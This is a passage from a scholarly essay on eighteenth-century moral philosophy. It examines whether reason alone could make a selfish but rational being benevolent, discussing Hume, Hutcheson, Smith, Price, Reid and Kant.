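Real inequalities are rarely so complete or so permanent. Hume says that civilized Europeans thought themselves so superior to the Indians that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity, though his phrase "tempted us to imagine" suggests he thought they had misjudged the difference. He says that women in many nations have been reduced to something like slavery, but can usually break up the men's confederacy against them. A cautious tyrant should consider whether his victims might combine, grow stronger, or find powerful friends, like the compassionate bystanders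 in Butler's sermon. These are good reasons for a strong selfish being to behave better. But they depend on facts about power that could change, and a being that reasoned well would notice when they did.

Hume also describes a solitary being that loves only itself and can supply all its own needs. He thinks it would always put itself before every other being, because it has no "ties, either of nature or of interest" to them. The writers who argued from self-interest could give the selfish reasoner ties of interest. Where people are roughly equal, watch one another closely and remember what they see, these ties might make it a reliable neighbour for its whole life. But it would still want its neighbours to be well only for what it got from them, which isn't benevolence. It would also judge kindness reasonable only when it expected something in return, and the dinner case is about a kindness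 that will never bring any return.

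## Hume's answer: reason sets no ends

David Hume agreed with Hutcheson that reason alone would give the selfish reasoner no motive to spare the strangers, but he went further and denied that reason requires anyone to look after his own interests. He also suspected that if morality depends on feeling, we can't say that it holds for any beings except ourselves. Hutcheson had gone some way towards Hume's view of self-interest, but he could not have accepted that morality might hold only for us.

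In the opening section of his *Enquiry*, which Lumen Learning's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* reproduces, Hume asks whether moral judgements should be "the same to every rational intelligent being" or depend, as our perception of beauty does, on how human beings are made. He puts the rationalist's case well. People reason about whether a man acted justly, though not about whether he is handsome. A prisoner on trial first argues that he didn't do what the prosecutor alleges, and then that it would have been innocent even if he had. He plainly relies on reason for the first argument, so it would be odd if the second required a different faculty.

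Hume eventually answers, in an appendix, that moral judgement requires both reason and feeling. We use reason to work out what an action tends to do to people, sometimes after a long and difficult inquiry. A feeling for their happiness then makes us prefer the useful tendencies to the harmful ones. The selfish reasoner could work out these tendencies as well as any judge, but Hume had already argued in the *Treatise* that reason alone could not make anyone prefer the useful ones.

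### Why reason alone moves nobody

The argument about motive is in the second book of the *Treatise*, in the part that opens with Hume's *Of liberty and necessity*. Philosophers like to describe a combat between reason and passion, he says, and to tell us to take the side of reason. He thinks that no such combat ever happens, for these reasons:

1. We reason either about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or about causes and effects, which we know from experience.
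2. Mathematical reasoning affects what we do only by helping us to judge causes and effects.
3. Reasoning about causes and effects affects what we do only if we already care about the cause or the effect.
4. So no reasoning moves us by itself.
5. Only something that could move us by itself could hold us back from what a passion prompts us to do.
6. So reason can't oppose a passion.

Hume's example for the second premise is a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone to learn what sum will pay his debt. He would have no use for the total if he didn't care about paying it. The third premise matters more. The selfish reasoner may discover that giving up its dinner would cure the strangers, but Hume says it can't concern us to know that one thing causes another "if both the causes and effects be indifferent to us." The being does care about its dinner, so the discovery matters to it only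 because it shows what it would lose by curing them.

The passions Hume describes include kind ones, so his remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" does not recommend selfishness. He begins by saying that the prospect of pain or pleasure is what moves us, which sounds like egoism, but a few paragraphs later he lists benevolence and kindness to children among our original instincts. He also says that when someone injures him he often wants that person to suffer, "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself".

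A rationalist can object to the first premise because it leaves out the kind of reasoning he believes in. Clarke thought that we also see by reason that some actions are fit, and that seeing this can move us. Hutcheson's argument about ultimate ends had a similar gap. Hume tries to close this gap with a second argument, about what passions are.

A belief can be true or false because it represents something, and it conflicts with reason when it represents that thing wrongly. Hume claims that a passion represents nothing. A man's anger, he says, no more refers to something beyond itself than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet high. If he is right, a passion can't be false, and no truth could contradict it.

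This looks wrong as a description of most passions. People are angry with somebody, usually about something, and a wish that the strangers would recover is about the strangers. But Hume doesn't need so strong a claim. If the strangers stay ill, someone who wished that they would recover was not mistaken, unlike someone who believed that they had recovered. The rationalist would have to show that a wish can be mistaken in some other way, perhaps because the thing wished for isn't worth having.

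### The scratched finger

Hume allows that we call a passion unreasonable in two cases, when a man fears something that doesn't exist and when he chooses means that won't get him what he wants. Even then, Hume says, only the judgement is strictly unreasonable, and the passion ends as soon as the man sees his error. If he wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and we convince him that it isn't, he stops wanting it.

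Where there is no error of either kind, Hume thinks that nothing we prefer is contrary to reason. He gives three examples:

- preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger
- choosing one's own total ruin to save a complete stranger from the least uneasiness
- preferring what one admits is one's own lesser good to one's greater good

The man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched is far worse than our being with the dinner. Hume means that our horror at his preference comes from something other than reason. He isn't recommending the preference or denying that it is horrible. By the same standard, the man who ruins himself for a stranger is neither more nor less rational than a selfish reasoner, though he is about as far from selfish as anyone could be.

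The third example goes beyond anything Hutcheson said, since for him a reasonable man chooses the action that gets him the most of what his instincts incline him to. Suppose a being eats a dinner that it knows will make it ill for a month, and admits that it would be happier on the whole without it. It fails Hutcheson's test, but Hume would say it has made no mistake, since it knew everything relevant and wanted the dinner more. He says the circumstances in which we meet a trivial pleasure can make it prevail over one we know is much greater, just as a one-pound weight can raise a hundred pounds if its position gives it enough advantage.

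Most people are more prudent than this, and Hume attributes their prudence to certain calm passions, including benevolence, the love of life, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. These passions disturb us so little that we know them mostly by what they make us do. Reasoning doesn't disturb us either, so we easily mistake these passions for it. Hutcheson had explained in much the same way why people call benevolence rational, and Hume extends the explanation to prudence. He says that what we call strength of mind is the prevalence of the calm passions over the violent ones.

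On Hume's view, a selfish reasoner gives up pleasures today for larger ones next year because its self-love is calm and covers its whole life. A being that reasoned equally well but cared only about the next five minutes would be no less rational. The writers who hoped to lead a selfish being to virtue by showing that virtue was in its interest therefore needed it to have a steady concern for its own future. According to Hume, reason supplies neither that concern nor concern for strangers.

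Many readers will find this harder to accept than the claim about the finger. Someone who knowingly accepts a month of pain for a small pleasure seems to be making some kind of mistake, even if we can't find a false belief behind it. But if imprudence is contrary to reason even when it involves no false belief and no ineffective means, then reason does judge between ends, as the rationalists held, and Hume's argument no longer shows that indifference to the strangers is rationally acceptable. Anyone who thinks reason requires prudence but not benevolence needs a different argument.

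### From motive to morals

On Tilley's interpretation, Hutcheson kept his argument about what moves us separate from his argument about where moral ideas come from. Hume joined the two subjects. In the third book of the *Treatise*, in the section that Hume called *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he argues like this:

1. Moral judgements influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone has no such influence.
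3. So moral judgements are not conclusions of reason.

Hume supports the first premise with evidence. Moralists take great trouble to teach people their duties, which would be pointless if duties had no effect on them. Experience also shows that people often refrain from an action because they think it is unjust. The second premise is the conclusion of his earlier argument.

Clarke would deny the second premise, and Burnet probably would too. Both could accept that moral judgements move people and take this as proof that reason can move them.

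A more cautious rationalist thinks the selfish reasoner would see that it ought to help but feel no inclination to do so. This rationalist has to deny the first premise, at least in the sense Hume needs. A forecast of rain leads people to take umbrellas, but only because they want to stay dry. Moral judgements might influence people in the same way, because most of us want to do what is right. All of Hume's evidence is consistent with this, but his conclusion requires the stronger claim that moral judgements move us without help from any separate desire. That claim is closely related to what philosophers now call motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is moved to some degree to do it, at least if they are rational.

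Hume made the stronger claim because he thought that approving of an action is itself a feeling. But rationalists reject that view, so he can't use it as a premise against them. If the selfish reasoner said that it ought to spare the strangers and then, untroubled, did nothing to spare them, Hume would say that it was only repeating our words. The cautious rationalist would say that it had made a true judgement and ignored it. The argument gives us no independent way to decide between them.

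Another of Hume's arguments is directly about minds unlike our own. Rationalists say that right and wrong bind every rational mind. Hume replies that it is one thing to know virtue and another "to conform the will to it". To prove that moral relations are laws for every rational being, he says, one would have to show that seeing these relations must influence every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ in other ways. But we learn what causes what only from experience, and we have experience of very few kinds of mind. So nobody can prove in advance that a being who saw the fitness of helping would be moved to help.

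This is a fair reply to Clarke, who was confident that he knew how God's will responds to what God understands. It is weaker against someone who thinks a law can bind a being without moving it. Hume also says of such influences that "we ought never to extend" them "beyond experience". By that principle, he can't be certain that no rational being anywhere is moved by reasoning alone. He can say only that human beings don't seem to be, and that he has no idea how any other being could be.

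### What would reason discover?

The cautious rationalist can leave motive aside and say only that reason discovers right and wrong. Hume holds that reason discovers either relations or matters of fact, so he asks whether right and wrong could be one or the other.

Hume's best-known example of a relation is an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a tree that overtops its parent and kills it. He claims that this case contains every relation present when a man murders his father, and nobody blames the young tree. The argument isn't very convincing, because the man knows who his victim is and means to kill him, and Clarke could say that these facts change what his action is fit or unfit for. Hume answers that the man's will is merely the cause of the act, as the laws of matter are the cause in the tree, but a rationalist has no reason to treat an intention as just another cause.

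Hume does better in the appendix to the *Enquiry* with the example of ingratitude. An ungrateful man repays kindness with ill will, so his response is contrary to the treatment he received. But someone who repays ill will with kindness stands in the same relation of contrariety, and we praise him for it. So contrariety can't be what makes ingratitude wrong. The rationalist may say that ingratitude also involves a relation of unfitness, which the generous response lacks. Hume says he can't answer this until somebody explains what that relation is. A rationalist who thinks unfitness is too simple to explain in other terms will feel that this demand is unreasonable.

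Hume thinks reason can't find vice among the facts of an action either. If we examine a wilful murder from every side, we find motives, intentions and thoughts, but we don't find the vice until we look into ourselves and notice that we disapprove. He compares vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which the science of his time treated as perceptions in the mind rather than qualities of objects. He still considers vice and virtue important because, in his view, nothing concerns us more than our own feelings.

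Hume contrasts Oedipus, who didn't know that the man he killed was his father, with the emperor Nero, who knew all the facts when he had his mother Agrippina killed. Hume says we detest Nero because we have feelings against which he had hardened himself, not because we notice some relation that escaped him. The selfish reasoner would know as much as Nero did but would never have had those feelings.

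At the end of the section in the *Treatise*, Hume remarks that writers on morals start by saying what is the case and then, without explanation, begin to say what ought to be. He wants to know how the second kind of statement follows from the first. Clarke's argument for benevolence took this step without defending it. Hume's remark puts the burden on the rationalist to defend the step, though it doesn't prove that no argument could support it.

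### The person with no concern for others

Hume gives his own version of the thought experiment in the sixth section of the *Enquiry*, "Of Qualities Useful to Ourselves" (davidhume.org). He imagines a man made with no concern for his fellow creatures. The difference between their happiness and their misery matters less to him than the difference between two neighbouring shades of the same colour. If he had to choose between the prosperity of nations and their ruin, he would be as undecided as the donkey in the old puzzle, which stands between two equal bundles of hay. Hume then says the man is more like the same donkey between two pieces of wood or marble, because he has no desire for either outcome.

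This man and Hutcheson's selfish being could both know what makes a country prosper and what ruins it, and neither cares about the people who live there. But Hutcheson's being cares about itself, so it would take an interest in a country that its own comfort depended on. Hume doesn't say whether his man loves himself. If he does, we have to suppose that the fate of these nations can't affect him, because otherwise he would have a reason to choose.

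Hume and Hutcheson differ more in what they infer from the case. Hutcheson treats our concern for others and our moral sense as separate endowments, so we had to remove both from the selfish reasoner. Hume removes only the concern, and concludes that the man would also be indifferent to every quality of character, however helpful or harmful. The man would have no moral opinions of his own, and we don't need to add that he lacks a moral sense.

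Hume gets this result by arguing that moral approval and humane concern are the same sentiment. The same qualities of mind are agreeable to both, and both become livelier when the people affected are near us or connected with us. Astronomers concluded that the gravity that makes a stone fall also keeps the moon in its orbit, because they calculated the two effects and found them equal. Hume applies the same rule of reasoning to the two sentiments. But his evidence is much looser than an astronomer's, and Hutcheson could point to people who feel warmly for their friends and never think about anyone's virtue.

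Hume calls his indifferent man a "fancied monster" and compares him with an ordinary man who has a selfish heart. All else being equal, the ordinary man still prefers what is useful to people over what harms them. In a note, Hume describes a miser who sincerely praises hard work and thrift in others because he enjoys the thought of the wealth they bring. Yet the miser wouldn't part with a shilling to make an industrious man's fortune.

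Suppose we take away the dinner, so that sparing the thousand strangers would require no sacrifice. The miser would spare them, but the selfish reasoner, which has no sympathy, would have no preference. If we put the dinner back, both might eat it, though the miser could admire someone who gave it up. We therefore learn more about a being from what it chooses when it has nothing to lose than from what it chooses when it has something to lose.

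Hume doubted that a selfish but reasoning being has ever existed. He says in the *Treatise* that no nation, and no single person in any nation, has ever lacked moral feelings altogether, and that only disease or madness could destroy them. This claim about human beings could turn out to be false, and we can't infer from it what other rational creatures would be like.

### Sympathy

Hutcheson treated the moral sense as an original part of our nature, which we can describe but not explain. Hume thought it absurd to suppose a separate instinct for each of our duties, because their number is almost infinite and nature usually produces great variety from a few principles. He found a more general principle in sympathy, by which he meant the way feelings pass from one person to another.

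In the *Treatise*, sympathy begins when we notice a sign of what someone feels, such as a groan, or a cause of it, such as a surgeon laying out his instruments. We infer the feeling and so form an idea of it. For Hume, an idea is a faint copy of an experience, differing from it mainly in liveliness. We are always vividly aware of ourselves, and because the other person resembles us or is close to us, some of that liveliness passes to our idea of their pain. If the idea becomes lively enough, it turns into pain of our own.

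Sympathy explains why we approve of someone's character when we set aside our own interests. We sympathise with the people his character helps or harms, and the resulting pleasure or uneasiness is our moral feeling towards him. We sympathise more with people near to us, so Hume says we correct for distance, much as we allow for far-off objects looking small. This correction lets us admire a good man in ancient history as much as a good neighbour, though we love the neighbour more.

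The selfish reasoner could hear the groan and correctly infer the pain, but its idea of the pain would never turn into a feeling. Hume's comparison of sympathy with belief about causes gives some reason to doubt that the process could stop at the idea. In both cases a relation makes an idea livelier, and Hume didn't think that beliefs about causes come from argument alone. If the selfish reasoner forms these beliefs as we do, its imagination already works in a similar way. But similar processes can still occur separately, and Hume doesn't prove that a mind capable of one must be capable of the other.

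Even people who sympathise don't always help. Hume says in the same note that sympathy grows into a real passion for other people's welfare only in the more generous minds, and that in narrower minds it produces little more than praise and blame.

Adam Smith, who had been Hutcheson's student at Glasgow, changed the account in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). In his version, we usually sympathise with someone by imagining what we would feel in his situation, rather than by catching his feeling. This is why we can be embarrassed for a man who is too foolish to be embarrassed himself. We approve of his feelings when they match the ones we get by imagining his situation, and we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would feel about it. Smith also has a version of the scratched finger, in which a humane man in Europe would lose more sleep over the coming loss of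 his little finger than over an earthquake that destroyed China, but would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save it. Smith thinks benevolence is too weak to explain this horror, so he credits it to reason and conscience, by which he means the judgement of the impartial spectator. The selfish reasoner could imagine the strangers' situation and predict what such a spectator would feel, but it wouldn't have the feelings itself, so for Smith too it would lack what approval consists of.

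### The letter of March 1740

Hume wrote to Hutcheson, by then a professor at Glasgow, for advice in March 1740, while preparing the third volume of the *Treatise* for the press. Dorothy Coleman, who edited Hume's *Letter to Francis Hutcheson, March 16, 1740 (extract)*, notes that both men thought the moral sense independent of religious belief, so someone who doubts that God exists can still be disgusted by cruelty.

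In the letter Hume asks Hutcheson whether he has put the comparison between vice and colours too strongly. Whatever Hutcheson replied, Hume hardly changed the passage. According to a nineteenth-century biography of Hume, available from Project Gutenberg, the only difference between the two versions is that Hume first called the discovery a "mighty" advance and later a "considerable" one.

Hume then raises a larger worry, that morality concerns only human nature and human life because, on both their views, it depends on sentiment. He says he wishes he could avoid this conclusion. If reason determined what is right, morality would be the same for all rational beings. But only experience could assure us that other beings share our sentiments, and Hume asks what experience we have of superior beings. He suggests they might have given us moral feelings to guide our lives, just as they gave us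 bodily sensations that they don't have themselves.

Hutcheson had relied on such a being to answer the charge that his theory made virtue arbitrary, and had suggested that God may have something like a moral sense. Hume's comparison with bodily sensations makes this harder to defend. A creator could give animals hunger without ever being hungry, so we can't infer from our approval of kindness that our creator approves of it.

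Hutcheson still had an answer, because he inferred God's benevolence mainly from the fact that the world, including our moral sense, tends to make us happy. We judge our neighbours in a similar way, by what they do. Hume would reply that we know from long experience how human actions and feelings go together, but have no such experience of God. This weakens Hutcheson's inference without showing that God is indifferent to us. In the letter, Hume moves rather quickly from saying that we don't know whether other beings share our sentiments to concluding that morality concerns only human life.

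Hume also assumes that Hutcheson agreed with him about what virtue is, and scholars dispute this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hutcheson may have thought that an action's goodness consists in its causing our approval, or that the action is already good and the moral sense lets us perceive this. In the later *System of Moral Philosophy*, he writes that we enjoy looking at a beautiful form because it was already beautiful, and he treats virtue the same way. If the second reading is right, Hume's conclusion doesn't follow from Hutcheson's theory, because a being without our sentiments would fail to perceive something real, as a deaf man fails to hear a sound.

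Hutcheson could tell the selfish reasoner that human beings approve of sparing the strangers and that God, as far as we can judge, does too, whereas Hume could appeal only to human approval. Hume was more guarded in print than in the letter. In the appendix to the *Enquiry*, published eleven years later, he writes that the standard of taste and moral feeling comes ultimately from the Supreme Will that gave each being its nature. Hutcheson might have written the same sentence, but he would have added that the Supreme Will is benevolent, which Hume does not say.

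## Later rationalist replies: Price, Reid and Kant

In 1740 Hume told Hutcheson that he wished he could avoid the conclusion that morality concerns only human life. Over the next half-century Richard Price, Thomas Reid and Immanuel Kant each tried to show that this conclusion was avoidable. All three denied that morality rests on feelings that some other rational creature might lack, but they disagreed about the selfish reasoner. Price thought that no such being was possible, while Reid thought that a being without a conscience would have no moral obligations. Kant wrote that moral laws hold for all rational beings, and later that a very rational being might never suspect that a moral law existed.

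### Where simple ideas come from

Hutcheson had argued that if rightness is a simple idea, it must be the perception of some sense. Price attacked this inference in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758), which Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in 2008. Price said that if he failed on this point, he failed in his main aim.

Price agrees that rightness is a simple idea, but he thinks simple ideas have more sources than Hutcheson allowed. Locke traced all our ideas to sensation and to reflection, the mind's notice of its own operations. Price adds the understanding, or reason, which compares things and discerns truths about them. He thinks it can do things that no sense can. A sense, he writes, "lies prostrate under its object", and is only a capacity for having one's own state altered. It presents particular things one at a time and can't form a general idea of them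 or find out what they are. If sensation were the same as knowledge, we would be satisfied with bright colours and loud noises and would never ask what caused them.

One of Price's examples is equality. When one straight line meets another at a slant, we see a wide angle and a narrow one. We can also understand that together they equal two right angles, whatever the slant. Our eyes show us the lines, but the equality isn't another line or a colour, so Price concludes that the idea of it comes from the understanding. He argues similarly about causes. We see one ball move and then another, but he thinks only the understanding supplies the idea that the first made the second move.

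Hume had traced the idea of a cause to our habit of expecting one motion to follow another. But Price needs only one counterexample to the claim that every simple idea comes from a sense, and equality seems to be one. If we perceived equality by a special sense, creatures with a different sense might find the same angles unequal, which hardly anyone would accept.

This still leaves open whether rightness is more like equality or more like sweetness. Hutcheson and Hume had compared virtue with colours. Price answers that we place colours in the mind because a sensation can't belong to a lump of matter. Strictly speaking, a coloured body is as absurd as a square sound. Nobody has found any such absurdity in calling an action right. That is a fair reply to the comparison, but not to Hume's point that we find no vice among the facts of a murder. Price would have to say that we recognise vice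 through the understanding, and that Hume was wrong to look for it by observation.

Price also argues that "right" can't simply mean "productive of happiness" or "commanded by God". If it meant the first, "producing happiness is right" would mean only that producing happiness produces happiness. If it meant the second, it would be pointless to ask whether we ought to obey God's commands. The selfish reasoner can work out by arithmetic that sparing the strangers would produce more happiness than eating the dinner, but on Price's view it has a further truth to grasp, that sparing them is right.

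For Price, a selfish but reasoning being would grasp this truth by intuition, seeing at once that it must be so, rather than by deduction, which takes several steps. He complains that people who deny that reason discovers right and wrong usually have only deduction in mind. The complaint applies to Hutcheson, who kept asking for further reasons to approve of the public good. Price could agree that such reasons run out, and reply that at that point we can see the truth without them.

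### The being with reason and nothing else

Price has a thought experiment of his own, about a being who has reason and no implanted biases at all. Unlike the selfish reasoner, this being doesn't start out with self-love. Price wants to show that it would come to love itself merely by knowing what happiness is, and that it would come to love others in the same way. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Any being that can feel pleasure and pain, and knows what happiness and misery are, must prefer happiness for itself.
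2. We don't need an instinct to explain this preference, because the nature of happiness explains it.
3. So something in happiness itself leads the being to seek it.
4. Other people's happiness has the same nature. It matters as much to them as the being's own happiness matters to it, and it is equally valuable whoever has it.
5. So the being couldn't be indifferent to their happiness, and would choose it for them over misery.

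Price argues plausibly that if a creature under torture liked its condition for its own sake, its pain would have to be pleasure, which is a contradiction. But the contradiction seems to arise because minding a pain is part of being in pain. Failing to mind somebody else's pain involves no similar contradiction. The selfish reasoner can say that the strangers are in pain and hate it, and that it doesn't mind, without implying that their pain is really pleasure.

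Price moves from oneself to others when he says that "something in happiness" draws the being to it. The being may be drawn to its own happiness because happiness is agreeable to whoever has it. That is a fact about the nature of happiness, but it gives each being a motive to seek only its own. Price asks whether the nature of things would not be inconsistent if happiness attracted us for ourselves and not for others, but it need not be. Something about winning makes every runner in a race want to win, and a runner is not inconsistent if she doesn't want the others to win as well.

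Price wouldn't need the comparison with self-love if he could show that happiness is equally valuable whoever has it. He thinks "happiness is better than misery" is as plainly true as "the whole is greater than a part". When a critic asks him to define "better", Price replies that the critic might as well ask for a definition of "greater", since both words stand for simple ideas. Hutcheson would have asked for whom the strangers' happiness is better. On Price's view, this is as odd as asking for whom a whole is greater than its part. The selfish reasoner can't refute Price, but it can use "better" to mean "better for someone". If it says that it finds no simpler idea when it thinks about the strangers, Price has to answer that it hasn't examined the idea properly.

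He also moves from approving of other people's happiness to choosing it. He can do this because he thinks nobody can see that an action ought to be done and remain unmoved. The more cautious rationalist denies this.

### Why people need compassion

If benevolence follows from understanding happiness, we should expect intelligent people to be very kind, but Price admits that rational benevolence in human beings is much too weak for our needs. He therefore distinguishes the affections any reasonable being would have, such as self-love, benevolence and the love of truth, from the instincts God has added. An affection strengthened by instinct is a passion, such as a parent's fondness for a child. Appetites like hunger and thirst are merely instinctive.

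Price says that he owes more to Butler than to anyone else, and like Butler he points out that we would probably forget to eat if we never felt hungry. But he is more hopeful than Butler about what reason could do. He thinks parents who fully understood the reasons for looking after their children, and were virtuous enough always to act on them, would not need parental affection. He also thinks people rely less on instinct as they grow wiser, and that there may be countless orders of superior beings who rely only on reason. If he is right, we should expect the selfish reasoner, which makes no mistakes, to have strong rational benevolence and to give up the dinner without any help from pity.

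Nobody needs much wisdom to want to escape his own torture, but plenty of intelligent people know that strangers are suffering and hardly care. If both concerns came from knowing what happiness and misery are, we might expect them to be closer in strength. Price could answer that we know our own pain much better than other people's. But if knowing someone else's pain means knowing that they badly want it to end, the selfish reasoner already knows this, and we still have no explanation of why it should care. If it means imagining the pain so vividly that one suffers too, the reasoner would need sympathy, which we supposed it doesn't have.

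Price is more convincing about the love of truth. He says that truth is the proper object of the mind, and that no intelligent being could be content with ignorance and error when it could learn without limit. It is hard to imagine a being that reasons perfectly but doesn't care whether it gets things right. If it wants truth for its own sake, it has an ultimate desire besides its own happiness, so it can't be quite as selfish as we supposed. But it might want truth only because mistakes would get in the way of its happiness. And even a being that loved truth for its own sake could learn everything about the strangers' illness without helping them.

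Price concludes that a thinking being can't lack benevolence, so a perfect reasoner with only selfish desires is impossible. He applies the same reasoning to God. If "better" reported only what some sense delivers, God would know that nothing in happiness makes it worth choosing, and we couldn't explain his goodness. Hutcheson took God's benevolence as his starting point, but Price explains it by God's knowledge of the truth about happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price*, he held that the fundamental principles of morality are necessary and don't depend on God's will. If he was right, Hume's worry about superior beings disappears, because a being with none of our feelings would still see what we see. But someone who isn't already sure that God is good has no reason to accept Price's argument about God.

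### Reid on ends that only reason can conceive

Reid held the chair at Glasgow that Hutcheson and Adam Smith had held before him. In his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he divides the principles that move people to act into mechanical, animal and rational ones. The mechanical principles are instinct and habit. The animal principles include appetites, desires and affections, and Reid puts kindness and pity here because they can move us without judgement. The rational principles are a regard for our good on the whole and for duty.

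Reid argued against Hume that reason does more than find means to ends we already have. He said that we couldn't even conceive of some ends without it. A dog can want the dinner in front of it, but to have the idea of its good on the whole, a being has to remember what it has enjoyed and suffered, foresee what its actions will lead to, and compare total good with total harm. Reid was inclined to agree with Price that an intelligent being with this idea couldn't fail to want its own good. So a man who knowingly gives up a greater good for a smaller one acts against reason, and Reid thought everyone would call him a fool.

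Hume could accept most of this. Reason forms the idea of our good on the whole, he might say, and a calm passion makes us want it. Reid complained that Hume reached his conclusion that reason serves the passions by calling everything that moves us a passion, including what everybody else calls reason. This complaint is partly fair. But the fact that we always want our own good once we have the idea of it doesn't show that reason produces the wanting. Reid himself says that a regard for these ends governs us by our constitution, a phrase Hutcheson could have used.

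The selfish reasoner fully possesses one of Reid's rational principles. Reid thinks it would lead such a being directly to temperance, prudence and courage, and indirectly to justice and humanity, because a social creature's happiness depends so much on other people. This argument is close to Shaftesbury's, and it fails in the dinner case for the same reason.

To do better, the selfish reasoner would need a regard for duty, which Reid says we can't reduce to interest. He thought the idea of duty was too simple to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid's Ethics* notes that G. E. Moore made a similar claim famous in the twentieth century, for somewhat different reasons. If Reid is right, we can't teach the idea to a being that lacks it by explaining it in terms of pleasure and advantage.

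### Approving as a kind of judging

Reid replies to the moral-sense school that moral approval includes a real judgement. When we approve of what someone has done, we usually feel pleasure and some goodwill towards him, but we also judge that he acted well. Reid supports this by comparing the remark that a man did well and deserves our approval with the remark that the man's conduct gave the speaker an agreeable feeling. The two can't mean the same thing, because if I deny the first, I only disagree with the speaker about the man, whereas if I deny the second, I accuse the speaker of lying about his own feelings.

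This argument works well against anyone who thinks moral statements report the speaker's feelings, but less well against Hume, who said we correct our feelings for distance and partiality before we praise or blame. Two people can disagree about whether a man's character would please someone who had made those corrections, without either of them lying.

Reid did not object to the name "moral sense", provided we remember that a sense can inform us of something. He says that our eyes give us sensations, but that we also use them to judge that bodies have certain qualities. In the same way, we use the moral faculty to judge that certain conduct is right.

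Like Balguy, he then objects that if approval were only a feeling, right and wrong would change with our constitution. He adds that we could infer nothing about God's goodness from our own moral ideas, a point Hume had already conceded in his letter to Hutcheson.

Reid saw that a sentimentalist could turn this charge around, since our judgements also depend on our constitution. He answered that a mind's constitution determines whether it makes a certain judgement, but not whether the judgement is true. A fever might convince a man that two and two make five, but they would still make four. A rationalist can therefore accept that some minds may be unable to see what is right and still deny that right and wrong are different for them. But the distinction helps only if moral approval is a judgement, and people might talk as if they were stating moral truths even if there were none.

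### Prudence without a conscience

Reid's account of the rational principles seems to allow for a being that has prudence but no conscience. The idea of one's own good doesn't contain the idea of duty, and he thinks that conscience, like our other powers, grows slowly from childhood and needs training. He describes such a person in the third of his essays, *The Principles of Action*. If a man doesn't perceive, by the light of his own mind, that some conduct is right and some is wrong, we could no more reason with him about morals than with a blind man about colours. We might prove to him that honesty was in his interest, but never that it was his duty. Reid isn't sure that such a man has ever existed. If one did, Reid says, he wouldn't be a moral agent and couldn't have moral obligations.

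Reid's view is very different from that of Clarke, who expected any rational being that did wrong to condemn itself. For Reid, the selfish reasoner has never been able to follow the proof, so it is more like Hutcheson's learned collector who has no sense of beauty than the gambler who follows a proof and goes on betting. Unlike Hutcheson, Reid holds that there is a truth about the strangers that the being has failed to see. But he doesn't think better logic would help it find this truth. He says that morals, like mathematics, rests on first principles that nobody can prove, and a mind might have all the mathematical ones and none of the moral ones.

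Reid counts the moral faculty as part of reason because its judgements can be true. Someone who takes "reason" to mean only the powers we use in arithmetic and in predicting consequences could accept nearly everything Reid says and still conclude that reason wouldn't make the selfish being benevolent.

### Kant's law for every rational being

In the 1760s Kant admired Hutcheson's work on moral feeling. By 1785, when he published the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he had decided that no feeling could be the basis of morality. He thought feelings differ too much in degree to give everyone the same standard, and that nobody can judge for others by his own feelings. He still ranked moral feeling above self-interest as a theory of morals, because people who appeal to it honour virtue directly rather than for what they gain from it.

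In the preface to *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (the title in an older translation), Kant says that a moral law must carry absolute necessity. The rule against lying "is not valid for men alone" but binds other rational beings too. He concludes that we must look for the basis of obligation "a priori simply in the conception of pure reason", which means independently of experience, rather than in human nature or our circumstances.

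Kant starts from the view that morality concerns every rational being and concludes that it can't depend on human sentiment. Hume had argued in the opposite direction, from morality's dependence on human sentiment to the conclusion that it doesn't concern every rational being. Both inferences are reasonable, so the dispute is about which starting point to accept. Kant says that everyone must admit his, but Hume had reluctantly rejected it.

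Kant also disagreed with Hume and Hutcheson about motive. In the *Groundwork* he describes a man who is honest but cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's sufferings, perhaps because he bears his own so patiently. Kant thinks this man could still help people because it is his duty, and that he would show more moral worth in doing so than a man who helps because he enjoys it. In Kant's view he doesn't need a kind affection first, because recognizing the moral law itself produces a feeling, called respect, that can oppose his inclinations.

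So the *Groundwork* seems to suggest that a selfish reasoner would see benevolence as reasonable. The reasoner's coldness is no obstacle, and it can act on the moral law if it recognizes it. We still need to know what would lead it to recognize the law.

### The man who refuses all help

Kant's test for an action is whether you could will the principle you are acting on, which he calls your maxim, to be a universal law. One of his examples in the *Groundwork* is about a man whose own life is going well and who sees that others are struggling. He doesn't rob them or envy them, but he has no wish to help. The reasoning goes like this:

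1. The man's maxim is to give no help to people in need.
2. Imagine that everyone acted on this maxim, as if by a law of nature.
3. The human race could survive in such a world. Kant thinks it might even be better off than in ours, where people talk a lot about kindness and cheat when they can.
4. But the man can't will that world to exist, because he may one day need other people's help, and he would have deprived himself of any hope of it.
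5. So his will "would conflict with itself", and he mustn't act on the maxim.

In Kant's test, the being imagines a world in which everyone refuses to help. The test doesn't depend on what the being's own choice will cause, so secrecy makes no difference. Kant can seem to be appealing to self-interest, by warning the man that people who don't help won't receive help, but that warning would be no use in the dinner case.

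Some invented numbers show what the test does. Suppose that in the course of its life a being has ten chances to help others, at a cost of 1 unit of happiness each time, and needs help itself ten times, when help would be worth 20 units to it. Its own happiness is affected as follows:

- If everyone helps, including the being, it gains 190.
- If nobody helps, it gains nothing.
- If the others help and it doesn't, it gains 200.
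- If it helps and the others don't, it loses 10.

The test allows the being to compare only a world where everyone helps with a world where nobody does, and even a completely selfish being would choose the first. But it would most like the others to help while it refuses. It isn't confused in wanting this, since it knows that its own refusal won't make everyone else refuse. So that comparison gives it no reason to take the test.

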